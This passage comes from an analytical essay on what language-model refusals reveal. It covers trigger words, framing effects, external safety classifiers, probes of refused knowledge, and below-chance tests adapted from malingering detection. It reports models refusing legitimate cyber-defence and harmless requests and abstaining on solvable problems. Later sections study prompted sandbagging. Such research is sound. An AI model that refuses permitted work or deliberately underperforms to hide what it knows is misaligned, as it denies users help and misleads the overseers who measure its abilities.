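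The beginning of a reply can also cue a refusal. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that an apologetic opening was enough to make Olmo-3-7B, which had no refusal training, refuse both harmful and harmless requests. One harmless request was a question about stopping a Python process.

### Security words in a defence competition

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, looked for triggers of refusal in ordinary use. They analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, but the three models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B) refused 12.2% of them. The models refused requests containing at least one of 11 security terms, such as "exploit" or "payload", 2.72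 times as often as the rest (30.5% compared with 11.2%).

The models refused 21.8% of students' requests that mentioned permission, with phrases such as "blue team" or "authorized", compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers rewrote the requests that mentioned permission to leave it out, the refusal rate dropped to 13.7%. A model that weighed the user's purpose should have refused less often when students mentioned permission, unless it had learned that attackers often claim permission they don't have.

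The comparison of security terms is weaker evidence than the ratio suggests. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups of requests semantically equivalent, but they did not match the requests in pairs, and a student who writes "payload" may well be asking for something closer to an attack. They also counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "could be misused for", which a helpful answer about an exploit might contain as a warning. This search labelled 50% of a sample of 200 responses as refusals, while human readers labelled 35%.

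The published rates also imply that only about 118 of the 2,390 requests contained any of the 11 terms. These requests account for about 36 of the 291 refusals, so the other roughly 255 need a different explanation. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50% for requests with both a security term and a claim of permission, comes from ten requests, five of which were refused.

Campbell and colleagues reject the idea that keywords alone explain the refusals. They trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored each by how often it ranked a refused request above an answered one, where guessing gives 0.5. A classifier using both security terms and claims of permission scored 0.572, while one using embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the whole request, scored 0.827. The researchers conclude that the models refuse requests similar to harmful content without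 working out what the user intends. This explanation still credits the models with little understanding, but embeddings reflect both vocabulary and subject matter, so the score doesn't establish which of the two the models were using.

### The same request in a different frame

Refusal also depends on how a user introduces a request. Kanke (2026), in *DeflectBench*, asked four models to deflect attention from 80 claims by using a fallacy, such as attacking the speaker. The claims ranged from "Argentina won the 2022 FIFA World Cup" to "The Earth is flat". DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 almost never refused. The other two refused at very different rates according to the framing:

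| Framing of the request | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 37.6% | 32.8% |
| The user is running a political campaign | 85.2% | 100.0% |
| The user wants to manipulate an opponent | 66.2% | 99.9% |
| A debate coach is teaching students to spot manipulation | 0.6% | 0.0% |

By contrast, the average refusal rate for individual claims varied only from 19.3% to 30.3%. Kanke takes this as evidence that refusal depends on surface features of the request, not on the content of the claim.

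The averages understate how much the claims affected refusal. Two of the four models almost never refused, so an 11-point spread overall means a spread of about 22 points for the other two. Claude refused 54.3% of requests about true claims and 38.7% of those about contested ones, and in eight replies it said it was declining because the claim was true.

A more serious difficulty is that a model that understands these requests well might produce much the same table. Helping someone dodge a claim about Lake Baikal is about as harmful as helping them dodge one about Mount Everest, whereas a stated wish to manipulate an opponent changes what the user is asking for. The models also responded differently under the coaching frame, naming the fallacy in at least 89% of their replies, as a teacher would. The best evidence for a trigger comes from a narrower comparison. GPT-5.5 refused 2.0% of requests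 to avoid engaging with a claim when no fallacy was named, but 90.8% when the same requests began with "I'm running a political campaign". Even that sentence is relevant, since a developer may want a model to be stricter with political campaigns.

Earlier turns in a conversation can greatly change how often a model complies without giving it any such reason. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine models 60 questions about which institution of a given kind deserved a particular criticism. When the user first asked a harmless factual question on the same topic, compliance with the critical question fell in all nine models, and in Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell from 24.7% to 0.7%. When the model had first refused an exaggerated version of the question, Claude Opus 5 complied with the original 65.8% of the time, up from 29.3%, while Gemini's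 compliance fell to 1.7%.

The final question was identical in every condition, so its meaning cannot explain these changes. They may be shifts in the refusal threshold like those a blank picture can cause, which can occur however much or little the model understands. But a tester who asks about 1911 and then about 1989 in the same conversation could mistake an effect of order for an effect of topic.

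Grammar is another possible cue. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) finds that models associate sentence templates with particular subject areas, even after many rounds of training. A test that compares sensitive and harmless questions therefore needs to match their sentence structure as well as their length.

### When to refuse and why

A model that understands why a question has no good answer should be able to name the problem. *RefusalBench* tests this, starting with 100 questions that the leading models could all answer from a supplied passage. The researchers had four of those models introduce six kinds of flaw. In one example, the question asks when "the company" took control of India, and the passage mentions both the British and the Dutch East India Company. Milder flaws left the question answerable, and models lost marks for refusing in those cases. GPT-4o refused too readily and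 often misnamed the flaw. The researchers conclude from results across many models that knowing when to refuse and knowing why are separate skills.

The models' most common mistake was to blame missing information. When a question asked for more detail than the passage could support, they gave that reason 82% of the time and the expected one 8%. The researchers see this as shallow understanding, but their example of such a question asks for a city's average income when the passage gives only two people's salaries, and "missing information" is a sensible description of that problem. The models did much better where the categories overlap less, correctly labelling 83% of contradictions.

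GPT-4o's 54.1% accuracy in naming flaws is also far above the roughly 17% expected from random guessing among six reasons. Claude 4 Sonnet was good at both skills on these questions, although its accuracy in refusing for the right reason dropped from 73.0% to 36.1% when it had to work from several documents. A model can thus detect that something is wrong while identifying the problem only roughly. Son and colleagues propose a mechanism that would fit this, in which different kinds of refusal share a general commitment to decline that the model then makes specific. But *RefusalBench* tests flaws in supplied text, and a model that confuses two kinds of flaw may still have precise information about why a question about 1989 is sensitive.

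### Refusals from another system

In a commercial product, the system that refuses may not be the model being studied. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with several classifiers. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes them as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and stop the main model from responding. If they flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Claude Mythos 5, offered to a small group of users, was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. A tester who compared the two products might find that one avoided questions the other answered well, but that would not be evidence of what either had learned.

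A developer can change such a filter without changing the model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. In August it retrained the classifier, and biology requests went to the substitute model about 85% less often. To an outside observer, Fable 5 would have seemed to become much more discerning about biology. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* that an updated cybersecurity filter flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, which would have made the model seem less discerning.

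Filters can also distort a test in less obvious ways. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so something other than the question may trigger them. After a switch, the app uses the substitute model for the rest of the conversation, so someone who asks ten questions in one chat may be testing a different model from the second question onwards.

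OpenAI's filters can make one request affect later ones. According to *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may suspend a user's or a whole organisation's access to its most capable cybersecurity models after suspicious traffic, and requests then return an error. If a tester sends the same sensitive question a thousand times, earlier attempts may cause later ones to fail, so the trials can't be assumed to be independent.

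Testers can often identify these cases. Anthropic's app labels each response with the model that wrote it, and its API returns a stop reason for a blocked request unless the developer has set up a substitute. OpenAI returns a distinct error code. Jordan logged blocks by the providers' classifiers separately from the models' own refusals. Researchers who run an open-weight model on their own computers can leave out external filters, which is one reason so much of the evidence on refusal comes from these models.

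### Triggers alongside understanding

Defenders of hidden comprehension can accept nearly all of this evidence, because a model can have both a crude trigger and a rich representation. Zhang and colleagues took a collection of harmful requests that Qwen3.5-4B often answered and inserted an unrelated harmful word into them. In a separate conversation, they asked the model which word did not belong. Even on requests where the model was over 90% likely to name the right word, the insertion raised refusals by 19 to 33 percentage points. The model could recognise that the word was out of place and still refuse more often because of it.

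When Qwen refused a harmless request with a charged word added at the end, 98.6% of its refusals treated the word as part of what the user wanted. This interprets the request poorly, but it is more than a reflex to a string. Zhao and colleagues measured separate signals for harm and refusal, so a model could also represent a request accurately and refuse it for a cruder reason.

A refusal that a trigger fully explains is not evidence for or against understanding. Researchers can measure how much a trigger explains by varying harm and alarming vocabulary independently. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a test of this kind in which a model refused every harmful request, with or without trigger words. It refused 59% of harmless requests that contained such words and 8% of those that did not. In a second test, where fewer refusals left more room for differences, the refusal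 rates were 66% for harmful requests with trigger words, 59% for harmful requests without them and 12% for harmless requests with them. Harm had a much larger effect than vocabulary, though vocabulary also had an effect.

Jordan's results also count against a purely verbal trigger. Jordan rewrote the 265 refused requests that had asked for something usable, such as instructions or code, so that they asked for an explanation of the same topic. The models stopped refusing in 263 cases. A trigger that responded only to words for the topic would have continued to fire. A sceptic could answer that requests for instructions have a recognisable form, and that the rewriting removed it.

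### Controls for surface cues

Four changes to a question help to separate a reaction to its surface from recognition of its topic. Applied to the 1989 question, they give different predictions:

| Control | Changed question | If a surface cue causes the refusal | If recognising the topic causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Names the event in a different kind of sentence | Refusals fall if the cue was the sentence pattern | Refusals continue |
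| Translation | Asks the same thing in another language | Refusals fall if the cue was a string in the original language | Refusals continue |
| Same words, harmless use | Asks about splitting profits six to four | Refusals continue if the cue was those characters | Refusals stop |
| Sensitive meaning, other words | Describes the crackdown without its name, date or place | Refusals stop | Refusals continue |

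Paraphrase is the easiest control to pass. The Llama model that Xue and colleagues trained refused lightly reworded requests almost as often as the originals, although both were harmless. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), which studied whether models represent what a speaker wants, offers a design for a stricter control. It kept the final message identical and changed only the sentence before it, using eight phrasings for each intention, then tested its probe on a phrasing left out of the probe's training. A tester could end every prompt with "What happened, and how did the government respond?" and vary the wording of the earlier text that establishes whether the subject is 1911 or 1989.

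The results of translating the question are harder to interpret. If the model still refuses, a list of Chinese strings cannot be the cause, unless the translation contains a name such as "Tiananmen" that many languages share. If the model stops refusing, it may still understand the question. It may have stopped only because its refusal training included few examples in that language.

XSTest contains 250 safe prompts worded similarly to unsafe ones, along with 200 unsafe prompts. Its creators attributed needless refusals to "lexical overfitting", which *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) defines as sensitivity to certain words rather than meaning. If a model refuses these safe prompts, certain words can trigger its refusals. To find out whether those words explain all its refusals, the tester also needs sensitive requests that don't contain them.

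Those requests provide the strongest evidence, but only if the model can identify what they refer to. A model that answers a request describing the crackdown only vaguely may not have recognized the event. The tester should therefore ask, in a separate conversation, which event the description fits, and exclude any description whose event the model cannot identify.

A set of refusals that passed all four controls would be good evidence that something in the system recognises the topic, even if training produced the reaction. It would not show which part of the system recognises it. Anthropic's biology classifier is itself an AI system, trained on purpose-written examples to tell harmless requests from dangerous ones, and it might pass the same controls even if the model behind it never received the question.

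## Whether refusing a question requires knowing its answer

A model whose refusals pass all four controls probably recognises the topic of the 1989 question, but it may still be unable to say what happened. Its refusal is evidence that it has the answer only if it refuses questions it can answer more often than similar questions it cannot. The likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is:

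$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{knows the answer})}{P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{does not know the answer})}$$

By Bayes' rule, a refusal multiplies the odds that the model knows the answer by the ratio of its refusal rate on questions it can answer to its refusal rate on questions it can't. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the sensitive questions it can answer and 85% of those it can't. The ratio is 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, so a refusal would raise a tester's estimate that the model knows the answer from 50% to only 51.4%. Despite the 90% refusal rate, the refusal is almost worthless as evidence because the model refuses nearly as often when it doesn't know the answer.

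Repeating a question adds little evidence about whether a model knows the answer, because a model that has refused once will probably refuse again either way. Even if every refusal were independent, 20 in a row would multiply the odds that it knows the answer by about 3.

If the ratio is above 1, refusal is a sign that the model knows the answer, and if it is below 1, a sign that it doesn't. The ratio is 1 if refusal depends only on the topic.

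The ratio of a model's refusal rate on questions it can answer to its refusal rate on questions it can't may mislead if the two groups of questions aren't comparable. Suppose a test has 50 sensitive questions, of which the model can answer 20, and 50 harmless ones, of which it can answer 40. It refuses 90% of the sensitive questions and 2% of the harmless ones, whether or not it knows the answers. The ratio is exactly 1 within each set. Across both sets, though, the model refuses 31% of the questions it can answer and 68% of those it can't, a ratio of 0.46. Refusal then looks like a sign of ignorance only because the model knows less about sensitive subjects, as it might if censorship had removed material about them from its training data.

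### Questions that are sensitive because of their answers

Most topic-based refusals do not require the model to know the answer. The exception is a question that the model can recognise as sensitive only if it already knows roughly what the answer is.

"Who was Wei Jingsheng?" contains nothing political except the name. A model that declines because it recognises him as a democracy activist already has the basic answer, and it would have little reason to decline if it had never learned who he was. The likelihood ratio for such questions could therefore be high. If a model refused to describe 70% of the dissidents it could identify in other conversations and 10% of those it could not, the ratio would be 7. Even then, some of the refusals could come from a list of forbidden names, which is more likely to include well-known dissidents.

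The 1989 question falls in between. A model that recognises it as a question about a suppressed protest has part of the answer, but not necessarily the dates, the order of events or the number of deaths.

### Refused questions with known answers

To measure the ratio, a tester has to find out separately what the model knows. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of 3,668 questions on hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. They gave each question to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in open-ended form and as multiple choice with four options. They ran the open-ended version ten times for Llama, which refused in 10% of runs, and eight times for Qwen, which refused in 1.3%. Both models almost never refused the multiple-choice version.

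The researchers then grouped the questions by how often Llama had refused them: never, in one to five runs, or in six or more. Its multiple-choice accuracy was roughly the same in all three groups. The correlation between the number of refusals and a correct multiple-choice answer was not statistically significant.

Models can know the answers to questions they refuse. Qwen chose the correct option for 40 of the 67 refused questions analysed, when blind guessing would have got about 17 right. Assuming it guessed blindly whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 31. That may be an overestimate, because recognising the right option is easier than producing the answer unaided. Epifantsev and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models found the right option without seeing the question.

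The other lesson is that refusal does not indicate which answers a model knows. A real correlation could have gone undetected, but with this many questions it would have to be small. If the researchers tested all 3,668 together, a correlation stronger than about 0.03 in either direction would have been significant. For a model that refuses 10% of questions and gets half of them right, a correlation of 0.03 would mean refusing 10.9% of the questions it gets right and 9.1% of those it gets wrong. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.2, or about 1.3 after allowing for lucky guesses. The ratio is less certain for Qwen because it refused so few questions.

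When such a model refuses a question, an evaluator should therefore use the model's accuracy on similar questions to estimate the chance that it knows the answer.

When Epifantsev and colleagues removed the refusal direction from two models' activations for multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter barely changed. The direction therefore seems to carry little information about the answer. But both models are small, and the study tested only safety refusals on a single benchmark, so the result could be different for political questions.

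### Predicting refused answers from activations

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) looked for refused answers in the activations of three small chat models. They chose questions that such models tend to refuse and that have numerical answers, including questions about sensitive statistics for countries and occupations. They collected the numbers the models gave when they did not refuse. They also showed each model a neutral sentence that named the country or occupation but did not mention the statistic, and trained a linear probe to predict the model's number from its activations for that sentence.

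For some statistics about countries, the probes' predictions had a correlation above 0.8 with the numbers the models gave. The probes worked best on the largest model, where correlations were often around 0.7. They did much worse on political figures and invented names. Some probes trained on models that had not yet learned to refuse also worked on the finished chat models, so refusal training had evidently left at least some of this information in place.

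However, the probes predicted only what a model would say, whether or not it was true. Many of the statistics were poorly defined, and the researchers did not treat any number as correct. A high correlation shows that a model has a fairly consistent answer available, but that answer could be a stereotype, and it would count as answer knowledge only if it were right.

The probe might also be detecting something related to the answer rather than the answer itself. If a model represents how rich a country is, it could make up numbers for a dozen related statistics from that, and a probe could predict them all from wealth alone. Some of the refused information did seem to affect other responses. When the models compared pairs of occupations, the resulting rankings correlated above 0.7 with the probe's predictions for two of the attributes, although general associations could also produce consistent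 rankings. Stricter methods contrast the activations for different answers to the same question.

The study supports a weak version of the first lesson, that a model can have an answer to a question it refuses. It has no bearing on the second, because it did not test whether answers the models withheld were easier or harder to predict than answers they gave freely.

### Refusal as a sign of ignorance

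With ordinary factual questions, developers want the likelihood ratio to be well below 1, so that a model declines mainly when it would otherwise be wrong. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025; not the Pan and Xu who studied political censorship) introduces a measure of this, the Refusal Index, which is the rank correlation, across questions, between the probability that a model refuses and the probability that it would answer wrongly. An index of 1 means the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means refusal and error are unrelated.

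They estimate the index in two passes through a set of factual questions. In the first, the model may answer or decline. In the second, it has to answer the questions it declined. Each question then has two yes-or-no outcomes: whether the model refused it, and whether its answer was wrong. Much as in signal detection theory, the method assumes that each outcome occurs when a normally distributed variable exceeds a threshold:

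$$P(\text{refused and wrong}) = P(Z_R > \tau_R,\; Z_W > \tau_W)$$

The overall refusal and error rates fix the thresholds $\tau_R$ and $\tau_W$. The researchers then find the correlation $\rho$ between $Z_R$ and $Z_W$ that best fits the observed counts, and convert it to a rank correlation:

$$\text{Refusal Index} = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\rho}{2}\right)$$

They tested 16 models and used five datasets in all. On SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, the index was positive for every model, ranging from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The same formulas give the corresponding likelihood ratios for a hypothetical model that refuses half of the questions and would get half of them wrong:

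| Refusal Index | Refusals of questions it would get right | Refusals of questions it would get wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (lowest of the 16 models) | 46.0% | 54.0% | 0.85 |
| 0.34 (average) | 38.5% | 61.5% | 0.63 |
| 0.52 (highest) | 31.9% | 68.1% | 0.47 |
| 1.00 (perfect) | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Even at the highest observed index, a refusal only about halves the odds that the model knows the answer. If the hypothetical model answered the questions it refused, it would get almost a third of them right.

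Like $d'$, the index is meant to be independent of how often a model refuses. Pan and colleagues used four prompts to make five of the models more or less cautious. Relative to their means, the refusal rate varied about four times as much as the index. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the SimpleQA questions and GPT-4.1 refused 6%, so comparing refusal rates alone would mostly have measured caution. Not all of the estimates are reliable. The estimate for Gemma 3 12B, 0.25, lies outside its published confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.19.

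Pan and colleagues caution that the index may not extend to safety refusals. The flat accuracy that Epifantsev and colleagues found suggests that the index would be close to zero for the hazardous questions. A tester therefore needs to know what kind of refusal a model has given before inferring what it knows, and this is hard to tell from either the wording or the activations. Son and colleagues trained a probe to separate safety refusals from matched questions that the models answered. The same probe separated honest abstentions from their own matched questions with 80% to 86% accuracy. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds partly shared directions for ambiguous questions, gaps in knowledge and conflicts with human values, although it tested only two small models.

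### Abstaining on solvable problems

Changing the answer options may also make a model abstain more. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models 1,000 logic problems to judge true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, although every problem had a definite answer. An irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. One model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

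Without the option to abstain, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had abstained on. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models were denying an ability they had. This conclusion is too strong, because guessing would give 50% and the models got 79% of all the problems right. On these averages, they abstained on about 29% of the problems they would otherwise have got right and 57% of those they would have got wrong, a likelihood ratio of 0.5. The option made the models abstain far too often, but abstaining still indicated that a problem was harder for them.

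The models' explanations for abstaining were less informative. They were asked whether they had abstained because of their own limits or because the problem was unanswerable. In at least 94.6% of cases, they answered that the problem was unanswerable.

More recent models can also abstain too readily. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* reports a multiple-choice test on Arctic science in which ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of the questions that had a valid option. It abstained on 68.6% of all questions, which implies a rate of about 74% on those with no valid option, if the test had equal numbers of each. So its abstentions were only a weak sign that the right answer was missing.

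### Recognition without refusal

A model can also register that a question has no answer and then answer it anyway. The cotangent of −540° is undefined, and Python raises an error if a program checks whether the number 1 starts with the character "1". Models often confidently answer such questions with "0" or "True". Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, examined whether 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters register the problem before they reply.

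The researchers first removed the main patterns of variation among answerable questions, such as topic and format, from the activations. They then computed the average difference in activations between impossible and answerable questions. The resulting direction ranked a random impossible question above a random answerable one about 94% of the time. But the researchers found essentially no explicit refusals when they checked 50 impossible prompts per model and subject in a smaller group of models.

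A probe might detect only a surface feature, such as a zero in a denominator, even if the model does not represent that no answer exists. To test whether the probe's direction affected behaviour, Du and Hu added it to the activations of Mistral-7B. The model then treated valid questions as invalid 33 to 35 percentage points more often than when they added a random direction. Subtracting it had a similar effect in reverse. The results for three other models were less consistent, but they make it harder to dismiss the direction as a by-product of wording.

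The direction was nearly unrelated to the one for safety refusals, with an average cosine similarity of 0.087. That figure depends partly on the method, since the average was 0.24 before the researchers removed the shared patterns. Du and Hu conclude that the models have the information they need to abstain but that their refusal training does not use it. Unsurprisingly, training on harmful requests did not teach the models to decline impossible sums. Still, for these mathematical and programming questions, a model's failure to refuse does not show that it failed to detect the problem.

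The evidence for ordinary questions is weaker. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from Reddit, half of which rested on a false assumption. Probes ranked a question with a false assumption above a sound one about 70% of the time, compared with 59% for a classifier that used only the words of the question. The models' confidence in their answers did little better than chance, at 50% to 58%.

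Wagner then asked one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, to point out false assumptions instead of answering. With an ordinary prompt, it had explicitly challenged none of them. With the new instruction, it challenged 74% of the false assumptions but also 57% of the sound questions, so a challenge multiplied the odds that an assumption was false by only 1.3. When Wagner used the instruction only for questions the probe had flagged, the model challenged 42% of the false assumptions and 14% of the sound questions, which raised that factor to 3. The activations evidently contained information that the model did not use when it was given the instruction for every question.

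Recognizing that a question has an answer is different from knowing the answer. Using another set of questions, Wagner trained probes to separate questions the models answered correctly from questions with no answer. When applied to answerable questions that the models had got wrong, the probes grouped them with the correctly answered ones. The 1989 question has an answer, so a probe of this kind should group it with the 1911 question whether or not the model knows what happened in 1989.

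## Whether avoiding the right answer pushes scores below chance

Refusals are poor evidence of which answers a model knows, but wrong answers on a forced-choice test can be better evidence. Someone who recognises the right answers and avoids them will get fewer right than someone who guesses. Clinicians use this difference to catch people who feign an impairment, a method called symptom validity testing. A tester could try it on a model that seems to be hiding what it knows about 1989.

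### Symptom validity testing

*Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who pretended to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more, and he chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. Someone guessing would have a (1/2)¹⁰ chance, or about 0.1%, of getting ten wrong in a row, so the suspect must have been able to tell which set was worth more.

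With more questions, a respondent can get some right and still score too low for a guesser. If each of $n$ questions has $m$ options, the probability that a guesser gets $k$ or fewer right is

$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^{i}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{n-i}$$

On 100 questions with four options, a guesser gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} = 4.33$. A score of 14 is 2.54 standard deviations below that average. A guesser scores 14 or lower 0.54% of the time and 15 or lower 1.1% of the time, so 14 is the highest score that is significantly below chance at the 1% level.

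Adding answer options weakens the test because it lowers the chance score, leaving less room to fall below it. A model guessing at random would get ten questions in a row wrong 0.1% of the time with two options per question, 5.6% with four and 35% with ten.

### Why a score at chance proves nothing

Many people who feign an impairment realise they should not get everything wrong. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) report in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that about 40% of feigners in earlier experiments chose wrong answers on purpose, while 45% to 50% mixed right and wrong answers to look as if they were guessing. Below-chance scores therefore caught only 40% to 60% of feigners, while about 95% of genuine performers passed. If a tester initially put the probability of feigning at 50%, a pass would lower it only to between 30% and 39%.

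Orthey and colleagues tested whether the order of people's answers reveals that they deliberately mixed right and wrong ones. They asked 73 students to feign red-green colour blindness and pick the green square from a pair 100 times, and analysed only those who said they had mixed their answers. In the standard version of the test, these students' scores did not distinguish them from simulated guessers, but their sequences of answers did to some extent, because people who imitate randomness switch too often between right and wrong. This check would not work on a model that answers each question in a new conversation, because it has no access to its earlier answers.

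Clinicians also treat some scores well above chance as suspicious. The Test of Memory Malingering shows people 50 drawings, then asks them to pick each one out of a pair. Only a score of 18 or lower would be significantly below chance at the 5% level, but according to *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts*, an examiner should suspect feigning at 45 or lower. The cut-off can be this high because the test is easier than it looks, and people with real impairments usually do well. To set a similar cut-off for a language model, a tester would need scores from comparable models that are known to lack the knowledge.

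Even this depends on the person not recognising the test's purpose. *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* points out that people who notice how easy the task is may realise it is meant to detect faking and perform normally. Descriptions of these tests are easy to find online, so they are probably in the training data of most language models.

### Low scores without avoidance

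A score reliably below chance shows that the answers are not blind guesses. To conclude that the respondent recognised and avoided the right answers, a tester also has to rule out other causes. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, which applies the binomial test to hearing tests, lists technical and procedural errors as an alternative to feigning. On knowledge tests, respondents may also score below chance because a false belief leads them to choose a wrong option. The table shows the expected scores of hypothetical respondents on 100 four-option questions.

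| How the respondent answers | Right answers known | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses every time | 0 | 25 |
| Always picks the third option, which is right 25 times | Any number | 25 |
| Gives 15 known answers, avoids 45 and guesses the other 40 | 60 | 25 |
| Avoids 44 known answers and guesses the other 56 | 44 | 14 |
| Gives 44 known answers that the answer key wrongly marks as errors, and guesses the other 56 | 44 | 14 |
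| Picks a falsehood it believes 44 times and guesses the other 56 | 0 | 14 |
| Refuses 44 questions, which count as errors, and guesses the other 56 | 0 | 14 |

False beliefs are the most serious problem for political questions. If one option repeats the official account of 1989, a model that learned only that account will choose it and may score well below chance, even though it never learned the right answer. The memory test avoids this problem because nobody has prior beliefs about which drawings they will see.

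The test can also miss real avoidance. A model that knows and avoids 20 of the 100 answers has an expected score of 20, and would score 14 or lower only about 7% of the time.

### Below-chance perception in people

Psychologists have reported below-chance scores from people who were trying to do well. In 1993, Snodgrass, Shevrin and a colleague showed people one of four familiar words for a thousandth of a second, too briefly to see, and asked which it was. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

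Bazan, Kushwaha and colleagues (2019) summarise the results in *Phonological Ambiguity Detection Outside of Consciousness and Its Defensive Avoidance*. Under the "look" strategy, participants searched hard for any trace of the word, and under the "pop" strategy, they said whichever of the four words came to mind. People who preferred looking scored above chance when they looked and significantly below chance when they used pop. People who preferred pop did slightly better than chance with it. Shevrin's laboratory later replicated the pattern, as did Van Selst and Merikle.

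Snodgrass and Shevrin (2006), in *Unconscious inhibition and facilitation at the objective detection threshold*, stress that these low scores occurred even though people intended to do well. They also found larger effects in people who were worse at detecting the words, the opposite of what one would expect if people had consciously glimpsed them.

Critics doubted that the effects were real or unconscious. *Unconscious perception at the objective detection threshold exists* (Snodgrass, Bernat and Shevrin, 2004) responded by pooling 20 samples from nine investigations of undetectable stimuli. The average effect was large, at 0.88 standard deviations. In the 12 samples that reported detection, people judged correctly whether a stimulus had appeared about 50.4% of the time (95% confidence interval 49.6% to 51.1%), where chance is 50%. These results are stronger evidence against the complaint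 that participants could partly see the words than against doubts about below-chance scores, because the average effect also includes experiments of quite different kinds.

Another objection was that the pop strategy might make better use of faint conscious impressions. In that case everyone should have done better with it, but the people who preferred looking did worse. Snodgrass and colleagues also argue that a faint impression of a word resembles that word more than the other three, so it should raise scores and never lower them. This argument is good, but someone who distrusts the first word that comes to mind could turn a faint impression into a wrong answer.

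A more serious concern is that the average score across all participants was at chance, and the effect appeared only after the researchers divided people by preferred strategy. The replications make it less likely that this result was a fluke, but later studies from the same laboratory divided people by other traits. Bazan and colleagues tested 31 people with pairs such as "door" and "road", which sound like each other in reverse. People who scored high on a scale of social desirability tended to avoid the matching word. Each new trait makes it more likely that some pattern will appear by chance, much as having names for both "defense" and "vigilance" did in the 1940s.

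If the below-chance scores are real, they support only part of the clinical inference. The participants must have registered something about the words, but they were not trying to hide it.

### Telling small models to underperform

In April 2026, Cacioli published three studies that applied the clinical method to language models. The first, *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026), tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on 500 questions in each of four subjects: physics, law, psychology and economics. Every question had ten options, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. Each model answered every question under four conditions, including ordinary instructions and instructions to "deliberately underperform", for a total of 24,000 trials.

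Three models and four subjects gave 12 results for deliberate underperformance. Twelve tests at the 1% level would have an 11% chance of at least one false alarm, so Cacioli used a stricter level of 0.083% for each. To count as below chance, a model had to get about 29 or fewer of the 500 questions right, when guessing would give 50.

None of the 12 results was significantly below chance. The lowest accuracy was 15.6%, for Llama in law. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction and gave the same answer as before to 61–89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama's accuracy fell (from 57.6% to 41.8% in psychology, for example) but stayed above chance in every subject.

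Two of the models could avoid right answers when the instruction was more specific. Asked to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen got 2.4% of the economics questions right, and Phi got 3.0% in both economics and psychology. Each figure comes from about 167 questions, so Qwen's 2.4% is about four right answers. Guessing would give about 17, and would score that low about once in 7,000 tests. In law, where Qwen and Phi knew less, their scores of 12.0% and 8.4% were not clearly different from guessing. Llama never fell below chance, and in psychology it still chose the right answer 34.3% of the time.

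The test can therefore detect avoidance in models of this size, but an instruction to underperform did not produce it.

### A preference for certain positions

Llama underperformed mainly by favouring certain answer letters. Under ordinary instructions it chose the ten letters about equally often, but when told to underperform it chose E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%. In physics, its accuracy on questions whose right answer was E rose by 32.7 percentage points.

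The options had been in a fixed order, so the wrong answers listed at E and F might have been unusually attractive. Cacioli (2026) checked this in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* by giving the same three models all 2,000 questions again, both in the original order and with the ten options rotated by a random number of places. When told to underperform, Llama chose E 51.2% of the time in the original order and 49.9% after the rotation. Its accuracy after the rotation was 72.1% when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

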